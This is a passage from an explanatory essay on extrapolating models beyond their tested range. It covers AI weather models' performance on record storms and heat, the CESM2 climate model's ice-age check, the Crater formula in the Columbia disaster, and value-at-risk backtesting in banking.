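In both worlds, the modeller's best clue was true, because the damper warmed up and this changed the damping. But planners often have a plausible explanation for a misfit that turns out to be wrong. Comparing masses of 1 and 2 gave Oliver and colleagues some protection against this, though a false explanation could also pass that comparison. They acknowledge that their method can't detect an unrecognised process that affects the prediction but not the tests.

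The test problems are also simpler and better understood than a hospital. Their errors come from one weak component, and the researchers know the size of the measurement error because they added it themselves. A hospital has many weak components and poor records, and its staff can change their behaviour in response to the plan.

Researchers chose these examples to illustrate a problem, so the examples can show that a simulation that fits routine scenarios well may be badly wrong in novel ones, or that physical information can correct an extrapolation. They can't show how often either happens with the simulations people use. Estimating that requires records of real models and real outcomes.

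Most importantly for the planners, the laws in these test problems never change form. Friction at an effort of 20 follows the same smooth formula as friction at an effort of 2. Suppose the machine had a drive belt that began to slip at an effort of 5, so that its output stayed at 2.6 at any higher effort. Every observation up to an effort of 4 would be unchanged. An engineer who knew the efficiency and the friction law perfectly would predict an output of 3.0 at an effort of 6, which is 15 percent too high. The constraints that Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan placed on the discrepancy would not help, because they describe friction. The engineer could find the fault only by running a machine above an effort of 5 or by finding out how much load the belt can carry.

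## Weather and climate models tested on extremes they had not seen

Unlike the invented test problems, weather forecasting has a long record of real models and real outcomes. Forecasters find out within days whether a forecast was right, and their archives go back decades. Researchers can therefore build a model without data from the worst events on record and then check how well it forecasts events of that kind, an experiment the hospital planners can't run.

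### Equations and examples

A physics-based weather model starts from the current state of the atmosphere on a grid and calculates the next state by solving the equations that govern moving air and heat. Anything smaller than a grid cell, such as a single thundercloud, has to be approximated. The equations still hold in a record storm, but an approximation that works on most days may not. One reason is that different processes may drive extreme and average weather, as Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, a review of 73 studies.

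A learned model starts from the same current state but replaces the equations with a neural network trained on past weather. Most developers train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European weather centre, ECMWF, makes by combining old observations with a physics-based model. FourCastNet, one of the first such networks, takes in 20 variables describing the atmosphere and predicts their values six hours later. For a longer forecast, the program feeds each output back in as the next input. Training is a form of tuning with far more adjustable numbers. The hospital's bed program has one, while GenCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind, has about 57 million.

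The learned models have overtaken the physics-based ones on ordinary scores and run thousands of times faster. Messori and colleagues report that GraphCast, another DeepMind model, beat HRES, ECMWF's most detailed single forecast, on 90 percent of 1,380 measures. GenCast beat ECMWF's ensemble, a set of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, on 97.2 percent of 1,320 measures. But these scores average over the whole globe and every day of the test period, so nearly all the weather they cover is routine.

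*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) explains that learned models rely on physics-based ones for training data and usually for their starting conditions. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026), a comparison supported by the World Meteorological Organization, found that learned models make very accurate ten-day forecasts but smooth out detail unrealistically. This smoothing matters little for tomorrow's average temperature, but it can flatten the peak of a storm.

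### Storms removed from the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether the AI model FourCastNet could forecast the strongest tropical cyclones after training only on weaker ones. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record.

The researchers judged a storm's strength by sea-level air pressure, which is lower in stronger storms. They made five training sets from the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015. The first was complete. The second left out every sample in which the pressure fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics, which removed nearly all the Category 3 to 5 cyclones and a quarter of the data. The third left out the same amount of data at random but kept all the strong cyclones, to separate the effect of missing storms from the effect of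 having less data. The last two left out strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic.

Chance in training affects how well a network performs, so the researchers trained five copies on each set, 25 in all. Each copy then forecast 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, starting from 51 slightly different sets of conditions for each storm. That gives 5,100 forecasts per training set from any one stage of the storms' development.

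The model copies trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the others on routine checks of global weather, tropical weather, and Category 1 and 2 storms. They also forecast the tracks of the strongest storms about equally well. They failed only in forecasting the strength of the storms left out of their training.

The clearest example is Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds rose by 140 kilometres an hour in a single day. Nearly all the forecasts from copies of the model trained on strong cyclones reached Category 5, though about a day late. Every forecast from the copies trained without them showed Lee weakening at first and then slowly recovering, with the pressure above 980 hectopascals for all five days. Sun and colleagues class this forecast storm as Category 3, while a plain-language account of the same work by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues puts it in the range of Category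 2. Lee actually reached Category 5.

Nothing in the output would have warned a forecaster. All the runs pointed the same way, so someone who took this agreement as a sign of reliability would have trusted them more. Across the 20 storms, forecasts that began while a storm was still weak had some skill for the first day, but the forecast strengthening slowed sharply once the real storm passed the 988-hectopascal threshold. Forecasts that began with the storm already beyond the threshold showed it weakening towards the conditions in the training data. A few runs reached Category 5 pressures, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

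A copy of the model that would fail on Category 5 storms passed the routine checks as easily as one that would succeed, so passing them was almost no evidence (a likelihood ratio of about 1) that a copy would succeed on those storms.

The deficient copies' training data contained plenty of pressures below 988 hectopascals, in the large winter storms of the middle latitudes. Those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses. Lower pressure is also much more closely linked to stronger wind in the tropics than in the middle latitudes. An engineer who checked only whether a tropical cyclone's pressure was inside the tested range would have found that it was, although the cyclone's mechanism was outside that range.

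The copies trained without strong cyclones from just one basin support this reading. They forecast strengthening for every test storm in that basin, and many of their forecast storms reached Category 5. On 3 of the 13 test storms in the western Pacific, the copies trained without that basin's strong cyclones did about as well as the copies trained on complete data. They did worse on the rest, perhaps because the western Pacific supplies about half of the strong storms, which left them fewer to learn from. The copies could learn about strong Pacific storms from Atlantic ones because the same process drives both.

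Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecast winds were physically consistent. Above the lowest layer of air, the wind circling a cyclone blows at a speed that balances the pull of the low pressure. This balance holds in ERA5, but within about 200 kilometres of the storm's centre it failed even in the copies trained on complete data. Those copies still forecast the strongest storms fairly well, and the errors in the balance were no worse in the copies trained without strong cyclones. The failure to forecast the strongest storms therefore came mainly from the missing examples, and forcing a network to maintain the balance might not fix it.

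The experiment covers one early model and one kind of extreme. The researchers chose FourCastNet because it was public and took relatively little computing to train, although each copy took about a week on four processors. They expect other learned models to have the same limit because those models learn in much the same way. That is a reasonable guess, but newer models differ in how they represent uncertainty. Heat waves may also be easier than cyclones to extrapolate from weaker examples.

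### Rain that was new in one place

Unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024 provided an unplanned test similar to the basin experiment. GraphCast forecast the rain up to eight days ahead, a success that Messori and colleagues relate to similar events in other regions. The model had trained on data from the whole globe, so it had already seen such rain elsewhere. The result is encouraging, but it is a single event that researchers chose because it happened, so it doesn't show how often GraphCast forecasts extraordinary rain that never falls.

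*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, using ten years of hourly rainfall over south-east Texas. Its model, StormGen, takes a storm's first hours of rain and generates many complete continuations rather than a forecast, which engineers can use to test flood defences. The researchers ranked storms by how extreme their combination of duration and peak intensity was, then excluded from training all 96 storm windows beyond a set boundary, including Hurricane Harvey.

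StormGen produced 32 versions of each withheld storm. For a typical storm, 34.4 percent of the versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and the real peak. This share varied between storms but did not fall steadily with severity. For Harvey, the model received one hour of rainfall from around landfall. Its 64 continuations lasted 32 to 96 hours, compared with 71 hours in the reference record.

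StormGen and FourCastNet had different jobs, so this result does not necessarily contradict Sun and colleagues'. StormGen takes instructions as well as rainfall, and the researchers set it to generate a storm from the extreme end of its range, whereas FourCastNet had to predict an extreme storm from the state of the atmosphere. The hospital planners could similarly enter 100 admissions a day to simulate a pandemic, but the output would not be evidence that a pandemic was likely. Tsao and colleagues also defined "extreme" by the combination of duration and intensity, so a withheld storm might resemble one training storm in length and another in peak. They accept that StormGen is slightly biased towards longer, wetter storms, and they recommend treating its output as scenarios, not as extra years of record.

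In one study, a catalogue of 12 historical storms for two river catchments in Houston covered 60 percent of the flood responses from other, withheld storms. Adding generated storms raised the share to 76 percent.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Experiments that remove data require a lot of resources, so most researchers use extremes that occurred naturally. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each grid point and calendar month. The weather of 2020 broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind. There were far fewer separate events, because one heat wave breaks records at many neighbouring points.

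Zhang and colleagues compared HRES with three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. Across all cases on land, the learned models had smaller wind errors than HRES at nearly every lead time, and two of the three had smaller temperature errors at most lead times. But in record-breaking cases, HRES was more accurate for heat, cold and wind at almost all lead times, and its advantage was largest in forecasts a few days ahead. The same pattern appeared in 2018.

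The learned models' errors also grew almost in proportion to how far the weather went beyond the record. The models forecast heat records as too cool and cold records as too warm, as if each place had a soft limit that the forecast could not pass. They also predicted too few records. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

Two groups replied in October 2026. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out that the three learned models each give a single number and are trained to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40, 42 or 44°C. The best forecast of this kind is 40. On days that reach 42 or more, the high averages 43, so the forecast is 3 degrees too low on average. On days that reach 44, it is 4 degrees too low. Even a perfect forecast of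 the average therefore misses by more as the researcher selects more extreme days, whether or not the model can extrapolate.

The argument shows that growing errors do not prove a limit. It doesn't explain why HRES did better, since a single physics-based run can't predict which of the five temperatures will occur either, and the same selection of cases puts HRES at a disadvantage too. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. HRES still did better when they repeated the comparison on cases where the forecast, instead of the observation, broke the record.

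The reply also concerns the data used as the truth. Zhang and colleagues mostly judged the learned models against ERA5, on which they had trained, and HRES against its own starting conditions. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid, judging all models against the same reference each time. On heat and cold records, the learned models had smaller errors than HRES when judged against ERA5, but HRES was best when judged against its own starting conditions. The temperature finding therefore depends heavily on which reconstruction of the weather is closer to what really happened, which the comparison can't settle. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on observed records with either reference, so the evidence that the learned models are weaker there is more secure.

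Newer learned models produce an ensemble of forecasts, which lets forecasters estimate how likely a record is. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four of them against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on the weather over land in 2022. They scored only the part of each forecast beyond the old record, penalising false alarms as well as misses. In forecasts two days ahead, the learned ensembles scored 18 to 34 percent better for heat records and 34 to 41 percent better for cold records. For wind records, three scored 16 to 19 percent better, and the fourth, a deliberately small model, scored 29 percent worse.

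For heat, the learned ensembles' advantage over the physics-based ensemble grew as the threshold moved further beyond the old record. At two standard deviations past it, they scored 55 to 62 percent better. However, only 28 observed cases lie that far out, and the improvement came mainly from days without such a record. The physics-based ensemble had predicted these extreme records about eight times as often as they happened. On the 28 cases, one of the strongest learned models, WeatherNext 2, scored 18 percent worse than the physics-based ensemble when scored on the whole forecast. Planners could therefore draw different conclusions from these results, depending on whether they worry more about false alarms or missed events.

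Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that 39 to 45 percent of the heat records over land in 2022 were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent and 11 to 21 percent for two learned ensembles. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9 to 16 percent, so many of its misses came from a spread of forecasts that was too narrow. The learned ensembles did better than even the corrected physics-based ensemble on scores that also count false alarms.

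All of these studies test a weaker kind of novelty than Sun and colleagues did. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and a model trained on global data has many examples from Madrid. Some of the 2022 models had also trained on data from after 2017, so some of the limits in Wessel and colleagues' comparison were not new to those models. A local record is beyond the range of only one place, and the basin experiment suggests that a learned model can often handle that. None of the record studies separates its cases by whether anything similar had happened elsewhere, which would show where extrapolation begins.

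Messori and colleagues find that physics-based models keep an advantage on record-breaking events, but the evidence for this is narrow. Their formal review covers only journal articles, so it leaves out both October replies. They also report large and consistent gains from hybrid models. In one common design, a learned model steers the large-scale winds of a physics-based model, which then computes the local detail.

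### Strong storms inside the range

Cyclone forecasts show how a learned model can get much better at predicting extreme weather without extrapolating. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 178 cyclones of at least hurricane strength, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. For the 2025 storms they used FGN, the DeepMind model behind WeatherNext 2. They scored each model by the probability it gave to the places where the storm went.

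FGN scored better than the physics-based ensemble on about 90 percent of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be scored. Another 12 could not be scored because too few forecasts contained a recognisable storm in the right place. Excluding them probably didn't favour FGN, because its forecasts contained the storm 79 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for the physics-based ensemble. FGN also placed the areas of strongest wind more accurately.

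The learned model still made the peak winds too weak, as did GenCast, while the physics-based ensemble's average error in peak wind stayed below 10 percent. Both learned models had their final training on ECMWF's operational data, in which cyclones are stronger than in ERA5, but their storms stayed close to the weaker ones in ERA5, the data they first trained on. This suggests a fault in the training data, which tuning would reproduce, rather than a failure to extrapolate.

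FGN and GenCast reproduced the relationship between wind and pressure better than FourCastNet did. Chalumeau and colleagues ranked the storms by wind and by pressure and measured how closely the rankings agreed. The correlation was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, against −0.88 in the operational data. This is a looser test than the balance that Sun and colleagues checked, because it measures only whether deeper storms are windier, not whether the wind speed is right.

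These storms were not in the models' training data, so the comparison is a proper withheld test. But the models had trained on decades of other strong cyclones, and the large-scale winds that steer a storm are not rare. The result is good evidence of how the models will perform on next year's hurricanes, but weak evidence of how they would perform on a storm stronger than any in the training data.

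### How hurricane forecasters used the models

The National Hurricane Center in Miami, which issues the official American forecasts, first used such models in its real-time work in 2025. The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* describes how the center tested the models with partners before letting them affect any decision. It then gave forecasters a season to gain experience, and they began to consult the new models alongside the old ones. Hogsett describes 2024 and 2025 as a period of "learning and building trust in the new tools". Physics-based models stayed in use partly because the two kinds make different errors, so comparing them gives forecasters a better idea of the range of possible outcomes.

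*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the center's own figures for 2025. It compares each forecast with the storm's path and strength as analysts later reconstructed them. The table shows average errors for the official forecast and the DeepMind hurricane model on the same set of forecasts. Track errors are in nautical miles and wind errors in knots.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic track, official | Atlantic track, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific track, official | Eastern Pacific track, DeepMind | Atlantic wind, official | Atlantic wind, DeepMind |
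|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 13.1 | 12.3 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 | 17.2 | 17.3 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 | 20.4 | 21.9 |

The DeepMind model's track error was 18 percent smaller than the official forecast's at three days in the Atlantic, and 27 percent smaller at four days in the eastern Pacific. Its wind speed forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones in the Atlantic but worse in the eastern Pacific, where its three-day error was 12.9 knots and the official error was 10.5. The five-day figures are the least certain because they come from only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific. The official forecasts were also not independent of the model, because by then the forecasters were looking at its output.

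The Atlantic season included three Category 5 hurricanes, the second-highest number on record. One was Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October. Slides from NOAA, the center's parent agency, rank the DeepMind model as the best single model for Melissa's track and about as good as the official forecast or slightly better. Hogsett says the learned models settled early on Melissa's likely track and strength. But he warns against judging a tool by one storm and says the older models did better on others.

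Learned models can differ greatly in how they handle a storm's strength. In 2025, ECMWF's learned model had excellent tracks but no skill on intensity, according to *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), from the Florida television station Local 10. DeepMind trained its hurricane model on about 45 years of cyclone records as well as on global weather, according to Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025). Those records include strong storms at their real strength, which ERA5 understates, and this may explain much of the difference between the two models. ECMWF's physics-based model also had little or no skill on intensity in 2025, so the problem is not limited to learned models.

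Early results for 2026 are consistent with this. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, up to 6 September, the DeepMind model's five-day track forecasts were as much as 30 percent better than the official ones, and its intensity forecasts were about as good. It also reports that ECMWF introduced a correction for its learned model in August. In retrospective tests on 2025 storms, the correction cut the intensity error to a third of its previous size.

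The 2026 sample of strong storms is lopsided, with one hurricane in the Atlantic and ten in the eastern Pacific (Commander, 2026, *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*). The DeepMind model did well again on the Atlantic hurricane, Isaias, but Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, stresses that the learned models differ widely.

Another reason forecasters don't copy the most accurate model is that officials order evacuations based on these forecasts, and a forecast that swings back and forth every few hours is hard to act on. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, the DeepMind model had the smallest average track error, but its forecast track jumped around before settling. The official forecast moved steadily in the right direction. The center accepts slightly less accuracy in exchange for a steadier forecast.

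Its gradual approach suits the evidence fairly well, because each season brings dozens or hundreds of forecasts that anyone can check, and most hurricanes resemble earlier ones. The remaining danger, which Sun and colleagues exposed, is a storm stronger than any in the training data. A good seasonal record would not reveal this danger, so forecasters guard against it by keeping models that fail in different ways.

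### A climate model and the last ice age

The same problem arises with climate models over a longer period. People use them to plan for a world several degrees warmer, which no instrument has recorded. Modellers routinely check them against the warming since the nineteenth century, but a model can pass that check for the wrong reasons. Past climates provide a different check.

CESM2, an American physics-based model, reproduces the warming of the twentieth century well. Its climate sensitivity is high, meaning that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm its simulated world by more than 5°C. In 2021, Jiang Zhu and colleagues ran it under the conditions of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago, with huge ice sheets and less carbon dioxide. The simulated planet was more than 11°C colder than before industrialisation. Ice cores, sediments and other natural records indicate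 that the real cooling was about 5 to 7°C. The model's predecessor had simulated much less cooling. Zhu and colleagues concluded that CESM2's sensitivity was too high and that it probably overstated future warming.

They traced the excess to the model's clouds, and in 2022 they reported that two changes removed most of it. They deleted an inappropriate limit on the number of ice particles in a cloud, and they calculated the cloud processes in shorter time steps. The limit had left the simulated clouds with too little ice. As a cold region warms, the ice in its clouds turns to liquid droplets, which reflect more sunlight and so slow the warming. A model that starts with too little ice underestimates this effect. The revised model has a sensitivity of about 4°C and still reproduces the warming of the twentieth century.

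Two models with such different sensitivities can match the same century because particles from burning coal and oil cooled the planet while greenhouse gases warmed it. The particles did this partly by making clouds brighter, and this effect is about 20 percent weaker in the revised model. As an invented example, suppose greenhouse gases have pushed the climate towards warming by 3 units. One model warms by 0.6°C per unit and its particles offset 1 unit, so it warms by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2°C. Another warms by 0.75°C per unit and its particles offset 1.4 units, so it warms by 0.75 × 1.6 = 1.2°C. No record of total warming could separate them. If the greenhouse push later doubles to 6 units and the air becomes clean, the first warms by 3.6°C and the second by 4.5°C.

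The ice age had no factories, so industrial particles could not mask the difference in sensitivity between the two models. With a push of 8 units towards cooling, the first model cools by 4.8°C and the second by 6°C. The ice age therefore distinguishes between models of different sensitivity better than the twentieth century does, even though it is much further from the present.

The ice age is an imperfect substitute for the future. Scientists infer its temperatures indirectly, and its ice sheets affected the climate in ways that will not apply in a warmer world. Clouds may also respond differently to warming and to cooling. Zhu and colleagues used the ice age to revise CESM2, so the revised model matches it partly because of tuning. A warm period from the more distant past that was not used in the revision would be a fairer test.

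## Three models used beyond their tested range

Weather researchers can test a model on storms left out of its training data, but people who use a model in an emergency have to act before they can check its predictions. In 2003, NASA engineers used a formula tested on small pieces of ice and foam to judge whether a much larger piece had critically damaged a space shuttle. Before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, banks set trading limits using risk estimates that had matched the quiet markets of the preceding years. For decades, physicists designed fusion experiments with simulations that predicted more energy than the experiments released, until one experiment succeeded in December 2022. The shuttle formula and the banks' estimates are much simpler than a climate simulation, but their users also had to decide how far to trust a model with a good record outside the conditions in which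 it was tested.

### The foam that hit Columbia

On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers noticed the strike on film the next day, when the crew still had two weeks left in orbit. They had to judge whether the wing could survive re-entry, when superheated air can melt the aluminium beneath a damaged heat shield. To assess the tiles on the shuttle's underside, they used a formula called Crater, which estimates how deep a hole a flying object will make.

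The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the Crater model to an equation that engineers developed in 1966 for damage by micrometeoroids, tiny particles that hit spacecraft. Between 1979 and 1985 they adapted it to the shuttle's tiles. They mostly used it on launch days, to assess ice falling from the fuel tank. They had compared it with ice-drop tests in 1978 and foam tests in 1979 and 1999. Within the limits of those tests, Crater predicted more damage than occurred.

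The test pieces had a volume of at most 3 cubic inches, slightly more than a golf ball, and each hit a single tile. Nobody had tested anything larger because engineers did not believe that larger debris could hit the shuttle. They estimated that the piece that hit Columbia measured 10 by 6 by 20 inches, or 1,200 cubic inches, which is 400 times the volume of the largest test piece.

This enormous gap is less obvious in a list of Crater's inputs:

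| Input | Validated range | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density (pounds per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Speed (feet per second) | up to 810 | about 700 |
| Diameter (inches) | 0.4 to 2.0 | 6 |

Only the diameter was out of range, and only by a factor of three. The separate limits also allowed pieces far larger than any tested. A cylinder 2 inches wide and 40 inches long satisfies all four limits but has a volume of 126 cubic inches. Someone who checks inputs one at a time can therefore accept a combination far from anything tested.

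The Boeing engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had reservations about applying it to this piece of foam. Colleagues in California who had much more experience with Crater took no part in the analysis. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the aluminium to the heat of re-entry.

The Debris Assessment Team, the NASA and contractor engineers studying the strike, did not accept this result for two reasons. Crater had predicted deeper holes than the small test pieces made, and its formula ignores the dense layer at the bottom of each tile, which is much stronger than the rest. The engineers concluded that the foam had not gone through the tile.

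The engineers trusted the direction of Crater's error, not the number it gave. Hodges's a fortiori argument also relies on the direction of error, and it works only if that direction is known for the case at hand. The engineers knew it only for pieces the size of a golf ball. According to the board, Crater's precision outside its validated limits is unknown.

An overestimate can turn into an underestimate as the size increases. Suppose the real depth of a hole grows with the volume of the piece to the power 0.5, but a formula uses the power 0.4. If the formula's depth is 50 percent too large for the biggest test piece, it is 18 percent too small for a piece with 400 times the volume. The tile's dense layer was a better reason for doubt because it makes damage less likely at any size, but nobody had measured how well it would resist such a large piece.

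Crater did not apply to the wing's front edge, which was made of reinforced carbon-carbon panels. For these the team used a similar formula, which engineers had tested in 1984 by firing cylinders of ice at the panels. By this formula, debris striking at more than 15 degrees would break through. A separate analysis of the foam's possible paths produced 15 possible strikes, of which 12 were on tiles and one was on the front edge, at 21 degrees. The engineers reasoned that because foam is less dense than ice, a strike at up to 21 degrees would not penetrate. Some of them were uncomfortable with this step, but nobody analyzed the panels further.

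The engineers had some reason to expect less damage from foam, which is softer than ice and spreads its impact over a larger area. But in arguing from density, they adjusted for the material and not for the mass of the piece. The foam weighed about 760 grams, roughly 22 times as much as one of the 1984 ice cylinders, which would have weighed about 34 grams.

The foam had in fact hit one of the front panels. On 1 February, hot air entered through the resulting hole and weakened the wing until the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts. The extrapolation that failed was therefore the one from ice to foam, and the accident provides little evidence about whether Crater's estimate for the tiles was too high or too low.

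Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings* records that nobody fully presented the assumptions behind either analysis to the managers. The briefings did not cover the front panels, and the managers did not ask about them. The engineers knew they needed to find out exactly where the foam had hit, and they asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit. Managers treated the request as non-critical and did not pursue it. With pictures, the engineers might not have had to extrapolate.

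The managers' confidence came mostly from the shuttle's flight record. Foam had come off on more than 80 percent of the 79 missions with usable pictures, and the official case for continuing to fly included the claim that no flight had suffered serious damage in 112 launches. If every launch had tested the danger equally, 112 successes would put the failure rate below about 2.6 percent. But the foam that hit Columbia came from a wedge called the left bipod ramp. The board found that this ramp had lost foam on seven of 72 missions, including Columbia's last. The six earlier losses, none of which led to disaster, are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39 percent. NASA had not noticed two of the six at the time.

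Two flights earlier, a piece from the ramp measuring about 4 by 5 by 12 inches had dented an electronics box on one of the booster rockets. It had 80 times the volume of Crater's largest test piece, so engineers could no longer assume that only small debris would hit the shuttle. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, wrote during the flight that the reasoning for continuing to fly after that loss "was lousy then and still is". Her main concern at the time was the schedule of later flights.

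After the accident, investigators fired foam at real wing panels, and an early shot cracked one. The journalist Graham Warwick reported that on 7 July 2003 a 0.76-kilogram piece hit a panel at 777 feet per second and punched a hole 16 inches square, which surprised the testers. That speed matches the investigators' final estimate for Columbia. At that speed, the foam has about 23 percent more energy than at the 700 feet per second the engineers had entered into Crater. The board concluded that Crater was inadequate for judging debris damage at any stage of a mission.

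Engineers then turned to LS-DYNA, a program that calculates how materials deform and break in a collision. Before the accident, Boeing and NASA had not approved such programs for judging debris strikes, because checking their results against tests took too long. *Test and Analysis Correlation of Foam Impact onto Space Shuttle Wing* describes how investigators compared LS-DYNA with a test on the type of panel that the foam had hit. The results matched well, and NASA then used LS-DYNA to predict how hard foam, ice and other debris could strike the panels without damaging them. NASA also wrote a standard for models and simulations.

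Using LS-DYNA for other debris and other panels is still extrapolation. The board found that damage varied greatly with where the foam struck and with its mass and orientation, so a match between simulation and test on one panel is limited evidence about another. But LS-DYNA calculates the collision from material properties, and engineers had tested it with a piece of the right size.

### Value-at-risk and the quiet years

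Value-at-risk is an estimate of how much a bank could lose on its trades over a given period, at a stated level of confidence. If a bank's one-day value-at-risk at the 99 percent level is 10 million dollars, the bank expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred. Banks often calculate it by applying the price changes of several hundred past days to their present holdings. This is a simple simulation, and it can't produce a market move worse than those in its data.

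In the 1990s, regulators began to let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against trading losses. In return, the banks had to pass a test set out in the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Every quarter, a bank counts its exceptions, the days in the last 250 or so trading days on which it lost more than that day's value-at-risk. An accurate model produces 2.5 exceptions a year on average. A bank with up to four is in the green zone, and regulators usually do nothing. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, where regulators may require more capital. Ten or more put it in the red zone, which the committee treated as almost certain proof of a problem with the model.

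The committee admitted that no threshold could catch most bad models without also condemning many good ones. If each day is independent of the others, the chance of landing in the green zone follows from the model's true coverage, the share of days on which losses stay within the estimate:

| True coverage | Exceptions expected in 250 days | Chance of a green result |
|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 2.5 | 89 percent |
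| 98 percent | 5 | 44 percent |
| 97 percent | 7.5 | 13 percent |
| 95 percent | 12.5 | 0.5 percent |

A model that produces exceptions at twice the proper rate still passes the backtest 44 percent of the time. But an accurate model is about seven times as likely to get a green result as one with 97 percent coverage, so the backtest is a reasonable check for faults of that size. The committee wanted to detect them because a bank whose estimate covers only 97 percent of days may be underestimating its losses considerably. If daily results follow a normal distribution, the proper estimate is nearly 25 percent higher.

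These calculations assume the coverage stays the same all year. Suppose two banks' daily results have a standard deviation of $1 million in a quiet market, so the correct value-at-risk for each is $2.33 million. One bank's model would raise its estimate promptly if markets became more volatile, and the other's would take years to respond. In a quiet year, both banks expect 2.5 exceptions and are probably in the green zone. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the quiet year provides no evidence about which model would cope with a crisis.

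When the standard deviation doubles to 2 million, the slow model still gives 2.33 million. Losses then exceed this estimate on about 12 percent of days, which means about 30 exceptions a year. A model with 99 percent coverage would have ten or more exceptions in only about one year in 4,000. In 2007 and 2008, after the American mortgage market collapsed, several large banks reported well over ten exceptions in a single year.

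So the backtest can detect a model that fails in turbulent markets, but only after the turbulence has begun. In this example, the slow bank needs about 41 trading days on average to reach five exceptions and 82 to reach ten, and the formal count happens only once a quarter. By then the bank may have lost a lot of money on positions that looked safe under its model.

The backtest also ignores the size of a loss once it exceeds the limit. A trader who sells insurance against a market crash might earn a small fee every day and suffer a ruinous loss one day in a thousand. The value-at-risk on this trade at the 99 percent level is zero, because the trader makes money on more than 99 percent of days. The chance of a year with no exception is 78 percent. If the crash comes, it counts as a single exception, and the model stays in the green zone.

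The backtest also covered a shorter period than the capital rules, which were concerned with losses over ten days. The committee chose one-day losses because a bank's holdings usually change too much in ten days for a fair comparison. Analysts often convert a one-day estimate into a ten-day one by multiplying it by the square root of ten, about 3.2. This is sound if each day's result is independent of the day before. But in a crisis, prices may fall for days in a row, and ten equally bad days add up to ten times the loss of one.

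The yellow zone's penalties relied on a similar assumption about ordinary conditions. The capital multiplier was at least three and could rise to 3.4 for a bank with five exceptions. That increase is about what a bank needs to go from 98 to 99 percent coverage if its results follow a normal distribution. The committee warned that the increase might be too small if extreme losses were more common than that distribution predicts, as they are in most markets.

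The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, in a version that took effect in January 2023, still uses 250 days, 99 percent and the same three zones, but it now also applies the test to each trading desk separately. A desk with more than 12 exceptions at the 99 percent level, or more than 30 at the 97.5 percent level, can no longer use its own model to calculate capital requirements. Both limits are almost five times the number of exceptions that an accurate model would produce on average.

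A newer requirement checks how the model works as well as its results. Each day the bank compares the profit or loss calculated by its risk model with the figure from the more detailed system that values its trades. Over 250 days, the two sets of figures must rank the days in much the same order and have a similar spread. A poor match suggests the risk model omits something that affects prices. The comparison can reveal a fault in a quiet year, before it causes any exceptions.

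Comparing the two series can reveal only faults involving prices that moved during the year. If a model ignores the risk of mortgage defaults and no one expects defaults to rise, the two series will agree. The revised rules address some of these risks by requiring extra capital for those that regulators think a bank can't model. That extra capital does not depend on the model's record in ordinary markets.

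### Fusion simulations that learned from failed shots

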